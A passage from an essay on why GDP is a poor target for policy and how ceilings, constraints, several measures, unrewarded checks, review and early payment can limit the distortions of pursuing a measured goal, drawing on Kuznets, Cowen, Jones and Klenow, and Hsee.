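National income is one such measure, and governments have pursued it for decades. During the Depression, the economist Simon Kuznets led work on an estimate of the country's income for the United States Senate. He warned in his 1934 report that one could hardly infer a nation's welfare from the figure. It left out housewives' work and didn't show how income was shared or how hard and unpleasant it had been to earn. In 1962, when growth had become an official aim in many countries, Kuznets wrote that anyone who sets a goal of more growth should specify growth of what and for what.

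The usual measure today is *gross domestic product*, or GDP, the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. It leaves out leisure and most unpaid work. Pigou remarked that a man who marries his housekeeper lowers the national income. If two sisters-in-law who each look after their own mother swap mothers and pay each other £20,000 a year for the care, GDP rises by £40,000, though the mothers get about as much care as before. GDP also includes the sale of timber without subtracting the loss of the forest, and the repairs after a flood without subtracting the damage.

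These gaps would matter less if the missing things rose and fell with GDP. In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into one measure of welfare. Across the countries they studied in detail, its correlation with GDP per head was 0.98, though the typical gap between the two was about 35 per cent. France had 67 per cent of American GDP per head but about 92 per cent of American welfare, because French people lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes. So GDP is good at telling rich countries from poor ones, but it is a much less reliable guide to the choices finance ministers actually face, such as between longer holidays and higher output.

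Rewarding people for GDP also makes the figure less trustworthy. For many years, Chinese local officials were judged partly on growth, and they supplied the local statistics. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Wei Chen and colleagues re-estimated output from tax records and concluded that official figures after 2008 had overstated national growth by nearly two percentage points a year. The national statistics office had corrected the local figures fairly accurately before then, but it didn't increase its corrections as the exaggeration grew.

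Official attempts to improve on GDP have so far added other figures alongside it without replacing it. A commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended in 2009 that governments look at household incomes, their distribution and a set of other indicators. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the rules for national accounts, which countries aim to apply from about 2029. The new rules treat using up natural resources as a cost of production, which will reduce *net* domestic product, but GDP will still include the full sale of timber, for example.

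In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments asked for an expert group to propose a short list of indicators that could complement GDP and suit every country. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. The Pact called for the group's proposals by September 2026, followed by negotiations between governments. A short list will be easier to agree on than a single index because each government can decide how much each indicator matters. But this will also let a government quote whichever indicator has improved.

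### Cowen's defence of growth

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts much of this criticism but still thinks that growth should be society's main aim. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) he proposes maximising the sustainable growth of what he calls Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, household production and the environment to GDP. He says that in pursuing this growth, governments must respect human rights almost absolutely and must not risk the survival of civilisation.

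Cowen's argument depends on compounding. A country with an average income of £30,000 that grows by 1 per cent a year will reach about £81,000 in a century. At 2 per cent it will reach about £217,000. He thinks that a society this much richer than another will also do better by nearly every value people hold, since it can afford better health care, more education, more art and more help for those in trouble. People who disagree about which of these matters most can therefore still agree on growth. The trustee aimed for a larger fund for the same reason, which Cowen applies to centuries and to people not yet born.

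Over a decade, though, the faster country gets only about 10 per cent further ahead, and a difference of that size doesn't settle disagreements about leisure or equality. Cowen asks us to care about distant generations almost as much as about ourselves. Even someone who agrees needs policies that raise the growth rate for a century, and these are hard to find. A railway that makes a country 1 per cent richer once will leave it about 1 per cent richer in a hundred years than it would have been without the railway. The people who benefit most from lasting growth will also be far richer than those who pay for it now, so anyone who values an extra pound less when it goes to a richer person will give their gains less weight.

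Some growth may also go towards things that people enjoy only by comparison with what others have. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, describe a telephone survey that asked people in 31 Chinese cities how warm their rooms were in winter, what their jewellery was worth, and how happy they were with each. People with warmer rooms were happier with them, both within a city and between cities. Within a city, people with more valuable jewellery were also happier with it, but people in cities with more valuable jewellery were no happier with theirs than people elsewhere. This suggests that a country gains more when its growth goes towards heating homes than when it goes towards jewellery. But the survey asked only about satisfaction with the things themselves, so it doesn't show how growth affects satisfaction with life. Economists have argued about that since Richard Easterlin reported in 1974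 that Americans had grown richer since the Second World War without growing happier. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers answered in 2008 that life satisfaction does rise with income across most countries.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that no statistics office publishes Wealth Plus. To calculate it, somebody has to decide what an hour of leisure or a clean river is worth, and people with different ends will disagree. Until an office does publish it, a minister who tries to maximise Wealth Plus will probably be judged on GDP, and will neglect the river for the same reason that the teacher neglected reading. Cowen's argument is a strong reason to care about the very long run, but it gives much less help to someone who has to set this year's target.

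### What each safeguard costs

A *ceiling* stops the pursuit at a chosen amount. Hsee and his colleagues tested one in their third study, where participants again earned chocolate, this time one piece for every ten noises. When they reached 12 pieces, some participants got a message saying they couldn't earn any more. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that people with this limit sat through fewer noises and were happier than those without one. They earned about 9 chocolates on average, compared with 15 for the others, and both groups ate about 7, according to a blog summary of the paper, Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working*.

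That ceiling was well above what people ate. A ceiling of 3 chocolates would have left most of them wanting more, so whoever sets a ceiling needs some idea of how much is enough. A trust deed might tell the trustee to move the fund into safe deposits once each share reaches £160,000. If the price of boats then doubles, Ada will wish the trustee hadn't moved it. But the cousins can agree on a ceiling before any of them has grown attached to the balance, which is an advantage over asking Ada later.

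*Constraints* rule out some ways of getting the resource. Suppose the investment that would bring the fund to £360,000 involves evicting tenants, and the one that would bring it to £330,000 doesn't. A rule against evictions costs each cousin £10,000. That cost is easy to state, so the cousins can decide whether to accept it. But the rule covers only what its author thought of, and a trustee who stands to earn a large bonus might instead raise rents until the tenants leave. Constraints work better when the reward for getting round them is small.

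Using *several measures* can restore the balance between tasks. If Ben paid an equal bonus for reading, the teacher would go back to five hours of each. But he would first need a way to measure reading, and if he counted finished books, she might choose short ones. She would also have less reason to do anything he still didn't measure, such as talking to parents. Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the jobs instead. One teacher could run exam practice for a bonus while another reads with the children on a fixed wage, though a small school may not be able to afford two.

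It also helps to keep one measure free of any reward. Ben could give the children a short reading test each year that has no effect on anyone's pay. If exam marks rise for three years and the reading scores stay flat, he has probably been paying for exam practice. He then has to resist attaching a bonus to the reading test.

*Review* by the people concerned can catch problems that no figure shows. The trustee can write to each of the three cousins once a year to ask what the money is for and how much would be enough. A pension scheme with 100,000 members can't read answers from everyone, but it can survey a random sample of 1,000 and estimate the share who want each thing to within about three percentage points. Reviews are weakest when pursuing wealth has already changed people's ends. A cousin who has spent ten years admiring her balance will probably say that she wants it to grow, and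 the trustee has to decide how far to trust an answer that the annual statements helped to produce. It helps to keep the first year's answers and show them to the cousins again.

The trustee can also *hand the resource over early*, which leaves less time for the measure to go wrong. If the fund will grow by a fifth over ten years, she could pay each cousin £40,000 of their £100,000 now and invest the rest. Each would receive another £72,000 at the end, or £112,000 in all instead of £120,000. Ada would give up £8,000, but she could buy a small boat now and find out whether she likes being at sea for weeks at a time before she receives the rest. Ben could rent a room and start with ten pupils.

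But early payment can't be undone, and a 19-year-old cousin may spend the money on something he regrets at 25. It also splits up a sum that might have paid for something none of the recipients could buy alone. Much of what governments look after, such as a river or a court system, can't be divided into shares, so a government will have to rely more on constraints and on asking people. A trustee with three adult cousins and no shared project to protect can usually begin paying them sooner than she thinks.
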